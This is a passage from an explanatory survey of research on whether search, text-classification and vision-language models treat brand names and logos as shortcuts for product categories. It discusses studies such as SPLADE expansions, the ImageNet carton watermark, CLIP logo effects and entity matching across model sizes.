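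Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single example can't settle much, and they also counted the irrelevant words that three SPLADE models added. They treated an added word as irrelevant if the model gave it no weight in any document that correctly answered the query. By that standard, 19% to 26% of the added words were irrelevant on MS MARCO, the data the models were trained for, and 27% to 35% on a collection of other search tasks. These shares cover all irrelevant words, and nobody has reported what part comes from brands.

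### When the brand gets too little weight

A sparse model can also make the opposite error and give brand names too little weight. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Sparse Retrievers*, worked on search for the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They replaced the small language model inside SPLADE with a much larger one, Qwen2.5-3B, and found that the larger model often made this error.

For a query meaning "Elysee oil filter", the model gave the highest weights to words such as "oil", "filter", "fuel" and "diesel". Only one of the three Chinese characters in the name Elysee was among the top 16 words, in last place, and that character alone means "love". Someone who needs a filter for an Elysee would get filters for any car. For "old Jaguar water tank", the model added "raccoon", "jackal", "tiger" and "lion", because the Chinese name for Jaguar contains the character for a leopard.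 Here the model used the name's everyday meaning instead of the brand, the reverse of what happened with the Big Apple.

The researchers then changed the model to give extra weight to query words it had underweighted. They also limited how many words it could use early in training and changed how it combined information from different positions. Afterwards, all three characters of Elysee ranked among the top five, and the animals disappeared from the Jaguar query. On a public set of 1,000 shopping queries, the revised model put the right product first 25.3% of the time, up from 18.2%. That gain reflects all the changes and all kinds of words, so it doesn't isolate the effect of brands. Still, Song and colleagues give good reason to think that reducing a model's reliance on brands everywhere would harm some searches.

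### Names as private codes

SPLADE models sometimes expand a text with words that seem unrelated to it. Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026) studied these words in *Understanding Wacky Weights* and found that many are personal names, such as "edmund" and "roland". They noticed that "Pedro" could stand for ideas connected with Latin America, and they found similar pairings for other names. The model seems to use some names as labels for a general topic, so an odd expansion does not always mean that it has learned something false about the world.

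An experiment tested whether these words matter by removing them from queries and comparing the effect with removing the same number of added words at random. On MS MARCO, removing many of them hurt SPLADE-v3 more than random removal did, but made no clear difference to the older SPLADE-v2. On nine of ten other datasets, removing these words did no more damage than removing random ones, and sometimes slightly less.

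Polyakov and colleagues suspect that the models use such words to fit their particular training dataset. The kind of word also changed with the training data. A version trained on a different set of questions used Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic characters where the original had used names. This resembles a shortcut, since the words help on familiar data and contribute little elsewhere. However, these words seem to have been mostly useless outside the training data rather than harmful. A brand shortcut should do harm in a new category, so removing the brand cue should improve the results there.

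We should be careful with cases like "steve". The word may reflect a false association between a city's nickname and a company, or it may be a topic label that does little harm in practice. We could check by removing the word and seeing whether the ranking improves.

### A shop-trained model on other kinds of search

In a tutorial for customers, Qdrant, a company that sells a search database, fine-tuned a SPLADE model on Amazon shopping queries and compared it with BM25 and with a SPLADE model that others had trained on MS MARCO. The scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best matches are nearer the top of the first ten results.

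| Test data | BM25 | Ready-made SPLADE | SPLADE fine-tuned on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.333 | 0.362 | 0.389 |
| Wayfair (furniture) | 0.329 | 0.341 | 0.355 |
| Home Depot (hardware) | 0.349 | 0.391 | 0.384 |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 0.915 | 0.982 | 0.751 |

The fine-tuned model still beat BM25 at the two other shops, but its lead shrank from 0.056 on Amazon to 0.026 on furniture and 0.035 on hardware. It did slightly better than the ready-made model on furniture and slightly worse on hardware. It did far worse than both BM25 and the ready-made model on web search. The test used samples of 10,000 products and at most 2,000 queries. The company has an interest in showing that fine-tuning works, which if anything makes the poor result on web search more credible.

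The tutorial attributes that result to the model forgetting general language and treating "Apple" as a brand instead of a fruit, but it gives no measurements to support the claim about Apple. Qdrant also reports that fine-tuning raised the weights of brand names, and says this is because people who search for "Sony headphones" want Sony. It gives no figures for this either.

Even the claim about forgetting is uncertain. The settings that Qdrant published for a companion model start from plain DistilBERT, which has had no training in search. If the Amazon model also started from plain DistilBERT, it could not have forgotten web search because it had never learned it. The ready-made model would then have done better simply because it had been trained on web search. The 2022 Amazon experiment avoids this problem because it compared a fine-tuned model with the exact model it came from.

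### Brands on unexpected products

The tests so far measure whether a model finds the right kind of product. A newer question is whether it will recommend one from an unexpected brand. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) examined generative search, in which a language model answers a shopper's question with recommendations, sometimes after searching the web. Unfamiliar brands were at a disadvantage even when their products had the same specifications as those of familiar brands. Brands appeared to face an additional disadvantage when paired with products that did not suit them.

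This result is the closest of these to a direct test of a brand in a new category, although the finding is cautiously worded. It also describes a different failure from the one in the Samsung example. A model could correctly identify a refrigerator from its title and still rank it low because it does not associate that company with refrigerators. A test that checks only predicted categories would miss this failure.

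Searching the web might not remove the disadvantage. *The Popular Get More Popular* cites an observation by Chen and Koudas that language models include the names of brands they already know in their search queries. A company's first refrigerator could then be missing from the results before the model compares any products.

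## Do text classifiers read the category off the brand?

Text classifiers sometimes appear to infer a product's category from its brand, but the direct evidence consists of individual examples. *Text Classification for Predicting Multi-level Product Categories* (Jahanshahi, Ozyegen and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest one. It trained classifiers on about 3,100 grocery titles from one Turkish online shop, then tested them on products from six others. They misclassified "Doğuş sugar 1 kilogram" under drinks, in the tea subcategory.

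Doğuş is famous in Turkey for its tea. The product title contains the word "sugar", so this looks like a real case of the mistake that the Samsung refrigerator illustrates. Jahanshahi and colleagues blame the association with tea, but also suggest that brand names with an ordinary meaning can mislead a model, since "doğuş" is Turkish for "nativity". The second explanation doesn't fit this error very well, because nativity has little to do with tea. They didn't try the title with another sugar maker's name, which would have shown whether the brand caused the mistake.

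They list five errors but don't count how many involve brands. In another of the five, the model put the book *Report to El Greco* under paper products, probably because of the word "report". It also classified a high-protein milk as milk, which was wrong only because the shop had put it under "fit and form". The classifiers did worse at most of the other shops, but differences in wording and category definitions could explain that as easily as brands could.

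No published study seems to have masked, swapped or withheld the brands in a large set of product titles and counted how often a classifier's answer changed. The closest is *Consistent Text Categorization using Data Augmentation in e-Commerce* (Horowitz, Yanovsky Daye and colleagues, 2023), which tested a classifier that Yahoo uses to sort products into about 3,000 categories. The test used 9,000 pairs of titles for different versions of the same product, such as two shades of one lipstick. The classifier put both versions in the same category in only 73.8% of pairs, though most of the disagreements were between closely related categories.

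Horowitz and colleagues then trained a version on titles with every colour and size word replaced by a placeholder. Its consistency was 74.0%, no real improvement. The titles evidently differed in other ways that affected the model. Brands are unlikely to be the main reason, since two versions of a product normally have the same brand.

The same method would work with a list of brand names, but *The Popular Get More Popular* points out that a page without names can still reveal its brand through a typical phrase or a distinctive feature. In that audit, researchers swapped real and invented brand names on otherwise unchanged pages, but they measured which brands a search engine preferred, not how it categorised the products.

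Large retailers probably have the data to settle whether text classifiers infer a product's category from its brand. *Proactive and Automatic Detection of Product Misclassifications at Massive Scale* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2023) describes an Amazon system that corrected so many classification errors that a person would have needed 14.6 years to review and fix them. The paper doesn't break those errors down by cause.

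### Shortened product descriptions

Other researchers have changed product texts on a larger scale, though not to test brands. In *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance* (2024), Gholamian, Romani and colleagues tested how classifiers cope with the terse descriptions that companies write for customs. They had GPT-4 abbreviate some of the words in each description, remove some, or do both. The descriptions came from the Icecat catalogue of computers and electronics, and the classifier was DeBERTa, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on nearly 490,000 unaltered entries.

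They scored the results by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the products given a label that really belong there, and recall is the share of the products that belong there that received the label. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a catalogue contains 100 phone cases, and a classifier labels 80 products as phone cases, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the plain average over all categories, so a category with ten products counts as much as one with ten thousand. Weighted F1 gives larger categories more influence. Both appear here on a scale from 0 to 100.

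| Descriptions | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.3 | 97.8 |
| Some words removed | 67.0 | 85.1 |
| Some words abbreviated | 44.4 | 75.8 |
| Both | 41.7 | 67.6 |

Macro F1 fell by more than half when GPT-4 both removed and abbreviated words in the descriptions. People who classified 100 of the descriptions were right 76% of the time with the original texts and 72% with the altered ones, so most of the necessary information was still there. Abbreviating words hurt performance more than removing them, perhaps because an unfamiliar abbreviation can mislead a model in a way that a missing word cannot.

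GPT-4 was much less sensitive when used as the classifier. Its macro F1 fell from 92.8 to 84.9 when the prompt included five similar products with their labels, and from 77.5 to 71.0 when it didn't. The examples therefore raised its scores but don't explain its lower sensitivity.

These results show that the fine-tuned classifier depended heavily on seeing particular words in their usual form. They don't show that it depended on brands, because the changes could affect any word. In the published example, "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown" becomes "samsung alc820 mob. phone case" after both changes. The brand and model number lose only their capital letters, while "mobile" is abbreviated and "cover" and "brown" disappear. If brands usually survived, a classifier that relied only on brands should have lost very little performance, so the large drop is, if anything, a sign that DeBERTa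 was using other words. A test of whether it relied on brands would have to remove only the brand and compare the effect with that of removing another word.

### Searches that name a brand

A search query is usually shorter than a product title, so a brand can make up half or all of it. *A Chain-of-Thought Approach to Semantic Query Categorization in e-Commerce Taxonomies* (Duraj, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at eBay that assigns categories to queries without using clicks. A language model scores each of the broadest categories from 1 to 10 for how well it fits the query. The program keeps the best ones, scores their subcategories, and repeats this until it reaches the most specific level.

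For "canon camera", the top category was digital cameras, with a score of 10. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shopper was looking for accessories, the top categories became accessory bundles and flash accessories, each scoring 9. They repeated this with 15 selected queries. The average score rose from 2.6 to 7.2 for accessory categories and fell from 9.1 to 1.0, the lowest possible score, for the other categories.

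The words of the query stayed the same, so the stated intent must have caused the change. But the experiment doesn't isolate the brand's effect, because the word "camera" might have led to digital cameras by itself, and nobody tested the query without "canon". If intent can change the right category for "canon camera", it can presumably do so for "canon" alone, which could also refer to a printer. The researchers supplied the intent, whereas a shop would have to infer it, perhaps from what the shopper looked at earlier.

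The right category for a brand name can also depend on the country. Tigunova, Ricatte and Eraisha (2025), in *Locale-Aware Product Type Prediction for E-commerce Search Queries*, trained a classifier on searches from Amazon's stores in 20 countries, labelling each query with the type of product that received most of its clicks. The right category for "Roma" is laundry detergent in Mexico, perfume in Germany and other European countries, and book in the remaining stores. The classifier predicted laundry detergent for Singapore, even though its input included a code for the store. An earlier design, with a separate final layer for each country, correctly predicted book.

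Here a link between a brand and a product was correct in one market and wrong in another. It is the best example of the problem in a brand-only query, although "Roma" has other meanings and the paper gives no count of such errors. Sharing data between countries was still worthwhile overall. On human-labelled queries in Singapore, the shared classifier had a recall of 0.92, compared with 0.91 for the older design, both at a precision of 0.8. The mistake with "Roma" cannot be detected from those scores alone.

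A classifier can also err when it has learned too little about a brand. The query "little trees fresh shave" refers to a car air freshener made by Little Trees. In *Improving E-commerce Search with Category-Aligned Retrieval*, a classifier that had not been trained on this query predicted five categories, including groceries, beauty and gardening, but not car products. It seems to have relied on the everyday meanings of the words. The search engine ranked products from the predicted categories higher, which pushed the air freshener far down the page.

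The same system handled "raleigh bicycle" well. An ordinary keyword search had put a Raleigh handbag near the top because the name matched. The classifier predicted sports and outdoors, and the bicycles moved up. On average, though, favouring the predicted categories made the results slightly worse, lowering nDCG@10 from 0.273 to 0.255 over 2,000 queries. Even a fairly accurate classifier can therefore worsen search results if the ranking relies on it too heavily. This one had the right category among its top three predictions 83.2% of the time.

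### Planted shortcuts in reviews

Controlled evidence comes from other kinds of text, where researchers can plant a correlation and then reverse it. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this with Yelp reviews, rated from one to five stars, and with short comments that express one of four emotions. In the simplest case, they added the word "honestly" to every five-star review, 75% of four-star reviews, 50% of three-star reviews, 25% of two-star reviews and no one-star reviews. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on these reviews, then tested it on new reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed, where every one-star review contained "honestly" and no five-star review did.

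They planted several other cues in a similar way. One was a phrase drawn from a set of 15 with similar meanings, such as "frankly speaking". Another was a sentence saying the author wrote the review in a certain country or city, with countries more common in positive reviews and cities in negative ones. For style cues, a language model rewrote the texts to be formal or casual, or to sound like Shakespeare or Hemingway. The table gives BERT's accuracy when the pattern was kept and when it was reversed.

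| Planted cue | Yelp ratings | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 63.4% → 36.4% | 91.4% → 20.3% |
| Any of 15 similar phrases | 63.5% → 44.8% | 91.0% → 50.2% |
| A country or a city | 65.0% → 38.1% | 91.5% → 33.7% |
| Formal or casual style | 60.8% → 41.5% | 89.1% → 30.2% |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% → 33.3% | 73.7% → 18.7% |

BERT learned from the rest of the review as well as from the planted word, "honestly". If all five ratings are equally common, the best rule that uses only that word predicts five stars when it is present and one star when it is absent. That rule would score 40% on the original pattern and 0% on the reversed one, and BERT scored higher on both.

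As in the invented catalogue, even the best classifier for the training data would have lost some accuracy. Reversing the pattern is also a harsh test because it is like the two brands swapping their stock, whereas a real brand usually adds a new product and keeps selling the old ones. When the researchers planted the cues less often in the training texts, the gap between the two tests shrank in most cases.

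The result for countries and cities may be the most relevant to brands. None of the place names in the test had appeared in the training texts, so BERT must have used information from its pretraining about which names are countries and which are cities. Similarly, a product classifier that learned from a shop's catalogue that phone makers' names indicate phones might apply that rule to a phone maker the shop had never stocked.

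Cues in a text's subject matter had a smaller effect. The task was to predict a beer review's rating for how the beer felt in the mouth, and the researchers added an unrelated passage about its smell or appearance. When passages about smell went with high ratings in training, reversing the pattern lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 66.4%. When the added passage was always about smell and its rating matched the one BERT had to predict, accuracy was 91.2%. It fell to 69.5% when the two ratings were mismatched.

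Scores for three larger models from the Llama family usually fell less than BERT's, but not always. In the emotion test with countries and cities, BERT's macro F1 fell by 43 points and theirs fell by two at most. But with "honestly" in the Yelp reviews, the score of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fell from 72.3 to 16.1, while that of the 7-billion version fell only from 51.4 to 47.2.

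Cues in ordinary data can be weaker than planted ones but can still cause large drops in accuracy. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) tested simple classifiers on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 61.5% for one set of film reviews and from 88.8% to 51.4% for Kindle reviews.

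Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied correlations that were already present and then strengthened them. They used ChatGPT to mark which reviews mentioned a concept, such as music in a film review or food in a restaurant review. For a positive or negative label, they measured bias as

(accuracy with the concept − accuracy without it, for positive reviews) − (the same difference for negative reviews).

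A bias of zero means that mentioning the concept doesn't push the model towards either label. DistilBERT, fine-tuned on unaltered film reviews, had a bias of 12 points towards "positive" for reviews that mentioned music. Its accuracy on a balanced set of those reviews was less than three points lower than on the others, because its gains on positive reviews offset much of its losses on negative ones. Overall accuracy could hide a brand shortcut in the same way, with better results on a company's phones making up for worse results on its refrigerators.

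To strengthen the correlation between a concept and a label, the researchers removed every training text that mentioned the concept and had the less common label. For example, if most reviews that mentioned food were positive, they deleted the negative reviews that mentioned it. Across 12 concepts in four sets of reviews, DistilBERT's average accuracy on texts with the concept fell from 79.4% to 74.3%. The largest drop, from 74.1% to 58.1%, was for food in one set of restaurant reviews. Accuracy on texts without the concept also fell, from 78.1% to 76.6%, so some of the loss may be due to having less training data.

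Llama 2 showed similar patterns after fine-tuning. GPT-3.5, which saw only eight examples in its prompt, lost just 0.4 points on texts with the concept when the examples were biased. The bias did not depend only on a few words. Hiding the ten words most closely tied to music reduced DistilBERT's bias from 12.1 to 8.3 points, but hiding colour words in shoe reviews increased it from 1.4 to 5.9.

Models don't use every correlation in their training data. The more recent *UNMASK*, which searches for shortcuts automatically, tested ten features that were correlated with the label in a task about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more general-purpose training, relied on six. In a sentiment task, the models relied on none of the correlated features that the method found. Two different classifiers trained on the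 same product catalogue could therefore differ in whether they use brand as a shortcut.

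## Do image models read the category off a logo?

A product photograph can reveal the brand through a logo or a seller's mark, so an image model could take the same kind of shortcut as a text model. A well-documented case is the "carton" (cardboard box) category in ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of the training pictures in this category have Chinese writing across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) identified the writing as a watermark that names a carton factory or a contact there.

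### The carton watermark

None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has the watermark. A standard image network, ResNet-50, recognised 48% of them, compared with 76% of the test pictures overall. To check whether cartons were just hard to recognise, the researchers added a semi-transparent line of Chinese characters to every test picture. Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. In one example, the network classified a picture of a goldfish as a carton after the characters were added.

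The gain on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop in accuracy. Without the characters, ResNet-50 gave "carton" an average probability of 0.07% across all the test pictures. Adding the characters raised this by about 7.6 points, so mistaking other things for cartons probably explains only part of the 26.7-point drop in accuracy. The characters also ran across the middle of each picture, which may have made the object harder to recognise.

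The added characters repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" and did not name a factory, so the network responded to the look of the writing rather than to particular companies. Korean characters raised accuracy on cartons by 34 points, while English letters raised it by at most 8. A brand shortcut would be more specific because it would tie one company's mark to one kind of product.

CLIP, which learns from web pictures and their captions instead of ImageNet's labels, had a milder form of the problem. Adding the characters raised the accuracy of three versions on cartons by 12 to 16 points, or six to eight of ImageNet's 50 test pictures for the category. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images used to train such models. The characters almost never made CLIP label something else a carton, as the average probability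 of "carton" over all the pictures rose by no more than 0.03 points. They seem to have changed CLIP's label only in doubtful cases.

More training data reduced reliance on the watermark in some models but did not eliminate it in any. Deliberately removing this reliance is also difficult because reducing one shortcut can strengthen another, an effect that *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls puzzling.

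### How captions tie a logo to a product

CLIP works much like the bi-encoder in product search, with one encoder for pictures and another for text. During training, it compares each picture with many captions, only one of which belongs to it. The loss for that picture is

loss = −ln(probability given to its own caption).

Suppose a model has to match a picture to one of 10,000 captions, ten of which are about Apple products. A model that has learned nothing gives every caption the same probability, for a loss of ln 10,000 = 9.2. If the picture shows an iPod with an Apple logo, a model that recognises only the logo can narrow the choice to ten captions. This cuts the loss by three-quarters, to ln 10 = 2.3, even though the model still can't distinguish an iPod from a laptop.

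The model has to learn about the products to reduce the loss further, because the other nine captions share the brand and so act as hard negatives. But if most captions of pictures with an Apple logo mention iPods, the logo's embedding will also end up close to the embedding of "iPod".

To classify a picture with CLIP, an engineer compares it with a short text for each category, such as "a photo of an iPod", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on the categories. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that a spurious correlation in a fine-tuned model links a feature to the labels of a particular task, whereas pretraining like CLIP's has no such labels. A shop that uses a ready-made CLIP model can't find the model's spurious correlations by counting brands and categories in its own catalogue, because they come from web pictures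 that the shop has probably never seen.

### A search through 87,000 logos

In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) searched for logos that CLIP associates with particular objects. They used CLIP to compare captioned web pictures with descriptions of logos and kept the closest 1%, about 87,000 images. They checked 200 of these by hand and found that 2% were not logos.

They then chose a target category, such as "traffic light", and added each logo to the top left corner of a set of pictures. The logo's score was

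score = pictures that CLIP assigns to the target category / all pictures.

If CLIP labels 120 of 1,000 pictures "traffic light" when a certain logo is present, that logo scores 0.12. The researchers kept the 50 highest-scoring logos for each category. A logo can legitimately score high because it contains a drawing of a traffic light, so one of the researchers checked the 50 and removed such logos.

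They did this for four ImageNet categories: traffic light, parachute, iPod and starfish. In all four, CLIP's accuracy across ImageNet fell as they increased the number of logos on each picture from none to four. Precision for the target category fell more steeply, in some cases nearly to zero. They graph these losses but give no percentages in the text.

A precision near zero may be less serious than it sounds, because only 50 of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's test set are of iPods. If a logo made CLIP label just 1% of the other 49,950 pictures "iPod", about 500 of its "iPod" labels would be wrong and at most 50 would be right. Precision would be no higher than about 9%, but these errors would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

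Logos drawn at random from the same collection made no significant difference, so covering a corner of the picture does not explain the losses. This result also means that the harmful logos, which the researchers had picked as the 50 strongest of 87,000 for each category, are unusual. A typical company's logo may have little effect on which of these categories CLIP chooses.

### Cropping and masking

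Qraitem and colleagues tried two remedies that need no further training. The first crops each picture five ways, at the four corners and the centre, adds a mirror image of each crop, and averages CLIP's scores over all ten, so a logo in one corner is missing or cut off in many of the crops. The second uses a separate model to find the logos and covers them with black boxes.

Both methods recovered some of the lost accuracy, and cropping generally worked better on ImageNet. The researchers suggest this is because the object fills only part of the picture, so a crop can remove the logo and keep the object. In some cases, accuracy remained significantly below CLIP's accuracy on pictures without logos.

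Cropping would probably help less with shop photographs. The experiment put logos in the corners, but a refrigerator's logo is on its door, and any crop that shows the refrigerator well is likely to include it. Masking would still be possible if the other model found the logo, but it would also remove the brand when a shopper needs it, for example to find a part that fits.

### Logos that resemble the object and logos that appear with it

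For traffic lights, the search mostly found logos that combined the colours of the signal but showed no traffic light. The red, green and blue logo of an education programme for migrants led CLIP to label a parking meter a traffic light. The programme has no connection with traffic lights, so the mistake comes from the logo's appearance, and CLIP could make it with a logo it had never encountered in training.

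For iPods, the search repeatedly found the Apple logo, which doesn't look like a music player. CLIP must have learned the connection from pictures and text in which the logo and iPods appeared together. Of the four categories, only this one clearly parallels a brand name standing in for a product category. Qraitem and colleagues noticed some connection in meaning for the other categories too, but didn't sort the logos by cause.

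Even the Apple result has a less worrying explanation. CLIP had to choose from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and "iPod" is the only one named after an Apple product. A model that had learned only that the logo means Apple might well choose "iPod" as the closest label. If the list had included "iPhone" and "MacBook", CLIP might have chosen one of those instead. The experiment also didn't examine Apple's other products separately, so we don't know whether the logo would make CLIP label an Apple laptop as an iPod.

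The iPod shows how such a link can go out of date. Apple stopped making it in 2022, but old pictures remain on the web. Qraitem and colleagues warn that a model retrained on newer data may have different associations, because companies change how they use their logos. Their follow-up, *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025), reports more generally that models trained on lightly curated web data link concepts to unrelated visual signals.

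### When a logo stands in for the brand's name

Newer vision-language models take a picture and a question as input and produce a text answer. In many of them, a component called a projector converts the picture into the same kind of numbers that the language model uses for text. Because training pairs a company's logo with its name, the numbers for the logo can end up very close to those for the name.

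In *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with logos that contain no writing, such as McDonald's golden arches. The models often reported the company's name as text visible in the picture. OpenAI's o3 correctly reported no text for 47.3% of these logos, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 45.7%, and the open models Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.6 for 44.4% and 33.9%. All four could read text, getting at least 99.5% right on logos made only of text. Telling the models to report only text they could see did not solve the problem.

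Blurring the word "Samsung" in a photograph may not hide the brand if a distinctive symbol remains. Any link between the name and a product category could then affect the model's answer, as it could in a text model. Li, Chen and colleagues noticed associations of this kind, such as Nike with athleticism and Louis Vuitton with luxury, but they gave these only as examples and did not measure how often a logo changed the kind of product a model identified.

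*SpurLens* (2025) tested whether models rely on surroundings to recognise ordinary objects. It used GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, then ranked photographs by whether those things were present. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, recognised 88.0% of the objects in a standard set of photographs when the usual surroundings were there and 67.6% when they weren't. The two figures are for different photographs, so some of the 20-point gap could come from objects that were smaller or harder to see. Still, the gap suggests that models that answer in words also rely on what usually appears nearby.

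### Asking a model what a brand sells

*CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) contains about 15,000 questions based on online shopping material. One task pairs a brand's name, given as text, with a picture of a product and tests whether the model can tell if the brand sells that kind of product. The answer is yes or no, so random guessing would score about 50%.

The 13 models scored between 64.9% and 98.1%, and people scored 99.5%. A related task is to classify how a detected brand relates to the product on sale. The four possible answers are that it is the product's main brand, that it appears only incidentally, that the seller is using it to promote something else, and that the detection was a mistake.

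| | Does the brand sell this kind of product? | What is the brand's role here? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9% | 80.9% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 91.5% | 59.3% |
| ByteDance Seed 1.6 | 96.2% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 74.7% |
| People | 99.5% | 94.3% |

A model can evidently have accurate information about a brand's product range and still misjudge the brand's role in a particular listing. GPT-4.1 scored best on product range but was wrong about the brand's role in a quarter of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored worst on range but did better than GPT-4.1 on role. The difference matters for accessories such as phone cases, where a phone maker's logo in the picture may only indicate which phone the case fits.

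Neither task measures whether a model uses a logo as a shortcut. The question about a brand's range supplies the name and prompts the model for what the company sells, whereas a model that takes the shortcut uses that information unprompted. A model could also score well whether or not it takes the shortcut. Accurate information about Samsung's range may make a model less likely to label every Samsung product a phone, but it also includes the associations that the shortcut needs.

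The test is least informative about a brand's first product in a new category. Suppose a company that has only sold phones launches a refrigerator after a model's training has ended. The model would probably answer that the company doesn't sell refrigerators, which was true until the launch. To find out whether the logo interferes with recognition, we would have to show the model the refrigerator with and without the logo and ask what the product is.

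## Do large language models rely on such cues less?

There are good reasons to expect either answer. A large language model's training data includes text about Samsung refrigerators, so the model shouldn't associate the brand only with phones. But the data probably includes far more text about Samsung phones, which may also have strengthened the association with phones. No published study seems to have tested current models on a large set of products from outside each brand's usual category and counted the mistakes. The available evidence comes from related tasks and is mixed.

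In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a language model checked 500 Amazon listings for wrong brand labels, without any training examples, and classified 83.6% of them correctly. A simple rule that flagged any listing whose title lacked the maker's name got about 62% right. The model did better because it could use knowledge of how companies and brands are related. Most of its mistakes came from accepting unfamiliar publishers' names as plausible. Such knowledge may therefore be least useful for small companies, or for products released after the model was trained.

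The task didn't involve categories, though, and the CrossCheck-Bench results show that a model can know what a brand sells and still misjudge the brand's role in a listing.

### Films with the same title

The most relevant comparison of model sizes comes from entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using nine datasets that cover products, software, publications, books and films.

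They built three kinds of matcher from each model: a bi-encoder, a cross-encoder and a generative matcher. The generative matcher reads both records together, as a cross-encoder does, but answers "yes" or "no" in words. They used three pretrained versions of each model and ran every combination five times, for a total of 1,215 fine-tuning runs.

In the film dataset, a shared title was a nearly perfect cue for a match during training. Titles were identical in only 0.5% of the non-matching pairs in the training set and 0.4% of those in the validation set, which determined when training stopped. In the test set, the share was 28.7%. The dataset is small, so these percentages correspond to roughly four training pairs, one validation pair and 73 test pairs.

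The table gives the average scores on the test set, with the standard deviation over five runs for F1.

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, F1 | 97.6 ± 0.2 | 89.5 ± 4.7 | 85.0 ± 11.4 |
| Cross-encoder, precision | 96.9 | 81.7 | 76.4 |
| Generative matcher, F1 | 94.0 ± 5.2 | 88.3 ± 3.1 | 90.0 ± 5.8 |
| Generative matcher, precision | 90.9 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| Bi-encoder, F1 | 80.5 ± 0.6 | 79.9 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 1.7 |

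The larger cross-encoders found nearly all the true matches, with recall of about 99%, but accepted many false ones. If every true match had identical titles, a matcher that used only the title would accept about 182 true matches and 73 false ones, for a precision of 71% and an F1 of about 83. The largest cross-encoder was, on average, not much better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on the misleading cue. The cross-encoder's scores clearly fell as model size increased, but the generative matcher's scores varied so much between runs that its four-point fall from the smallest model to the largest could be chance. The bi-encoder, the design most relevant to product search, didn't get worse with size. It scored close to the title-only rule at every size, so its score may have had little room to fall.

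As a control, the researchers rebuilt the dataset so that about 6% of the non-matching pairs in both the training and test sets had identical titles. Every cross-encoder and generative matcher, regardless of size, then had an F1 of about 98. This supports the idea that the uneven split caused the drop. However, the new test is also much easier for a matcher that uses only titles, which would score about 96. A stricter control would have added exceptions to the training set and kept the original test set.

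### Were the larger models wrong?

Another doubt is that one of the published examples may well be mislabeled. The dataset labels two records titled *From Time to Time* as different films, though both name Julian Fellowes as the director. One gives the year as 2012 and the length as 95 minutes, and the other gives 2009 and "1 hr. 35 min." Zhang and colleagues explain that the years and durations differ, but the durations are the same. The 2012 record also includes a price, so its date could be that of a later release for sale.

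If many of the 73 test pairs are like this one, some of the larger models' answers that were scored as wrong were correct. We can't tell how many from one example, but two other results fit this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini, which was not fine-tuned on these records, had an F1 of 87.2 on the film test, well below the smallest cross-encoder. The 8-billion-parameter generative matchers trained on the other eight datasets did about as well on films as those trained on the film data. The larger models may therefore have tended, even before fine-tuning, to treat two records with the same title and director as the same film, whereas the small cross-encoder learned to follow the labels.

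The lesson for brands is then less clear. The larger models either learned a shortcut from the fine-tuning data or kept an earlier association that fine-tuning didn't change. An association of Samsung only with phones could survive fine-tuning in the same way, and it would cause real errors. But two films with the same title and director are very unusual, while companies that sell several kinds of product are common, and a large model's training data probably covers many of them.

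### What size and longer reasoning change

Larger models did better with another kind of change between training and testing. In a dataset of books, 82% of the matching test pairs had combinations of fields, such as publisher and page count, that never appeared in the training or validation data. The generative matcher's F1 rose from 73.2 in the smallest model to 91.5 in the largest, and the cross-encoder's rose from 58.7 to 65.1. Larger models may therefore handle unfamiliar combinations of fields better without being any better at ignoring misleading cues.

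*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares models across a much wider range of sizes, using versions of the Tülu 3 language model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. Those examples contained accidental patterns, such as short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, and all three versions learned them. The smallest was the most consistently affected, but there was no obvious trend with size. Larger models also had a slight advantage in the feature-strength experiments, since the weakest features did somewhat better in a larger model.

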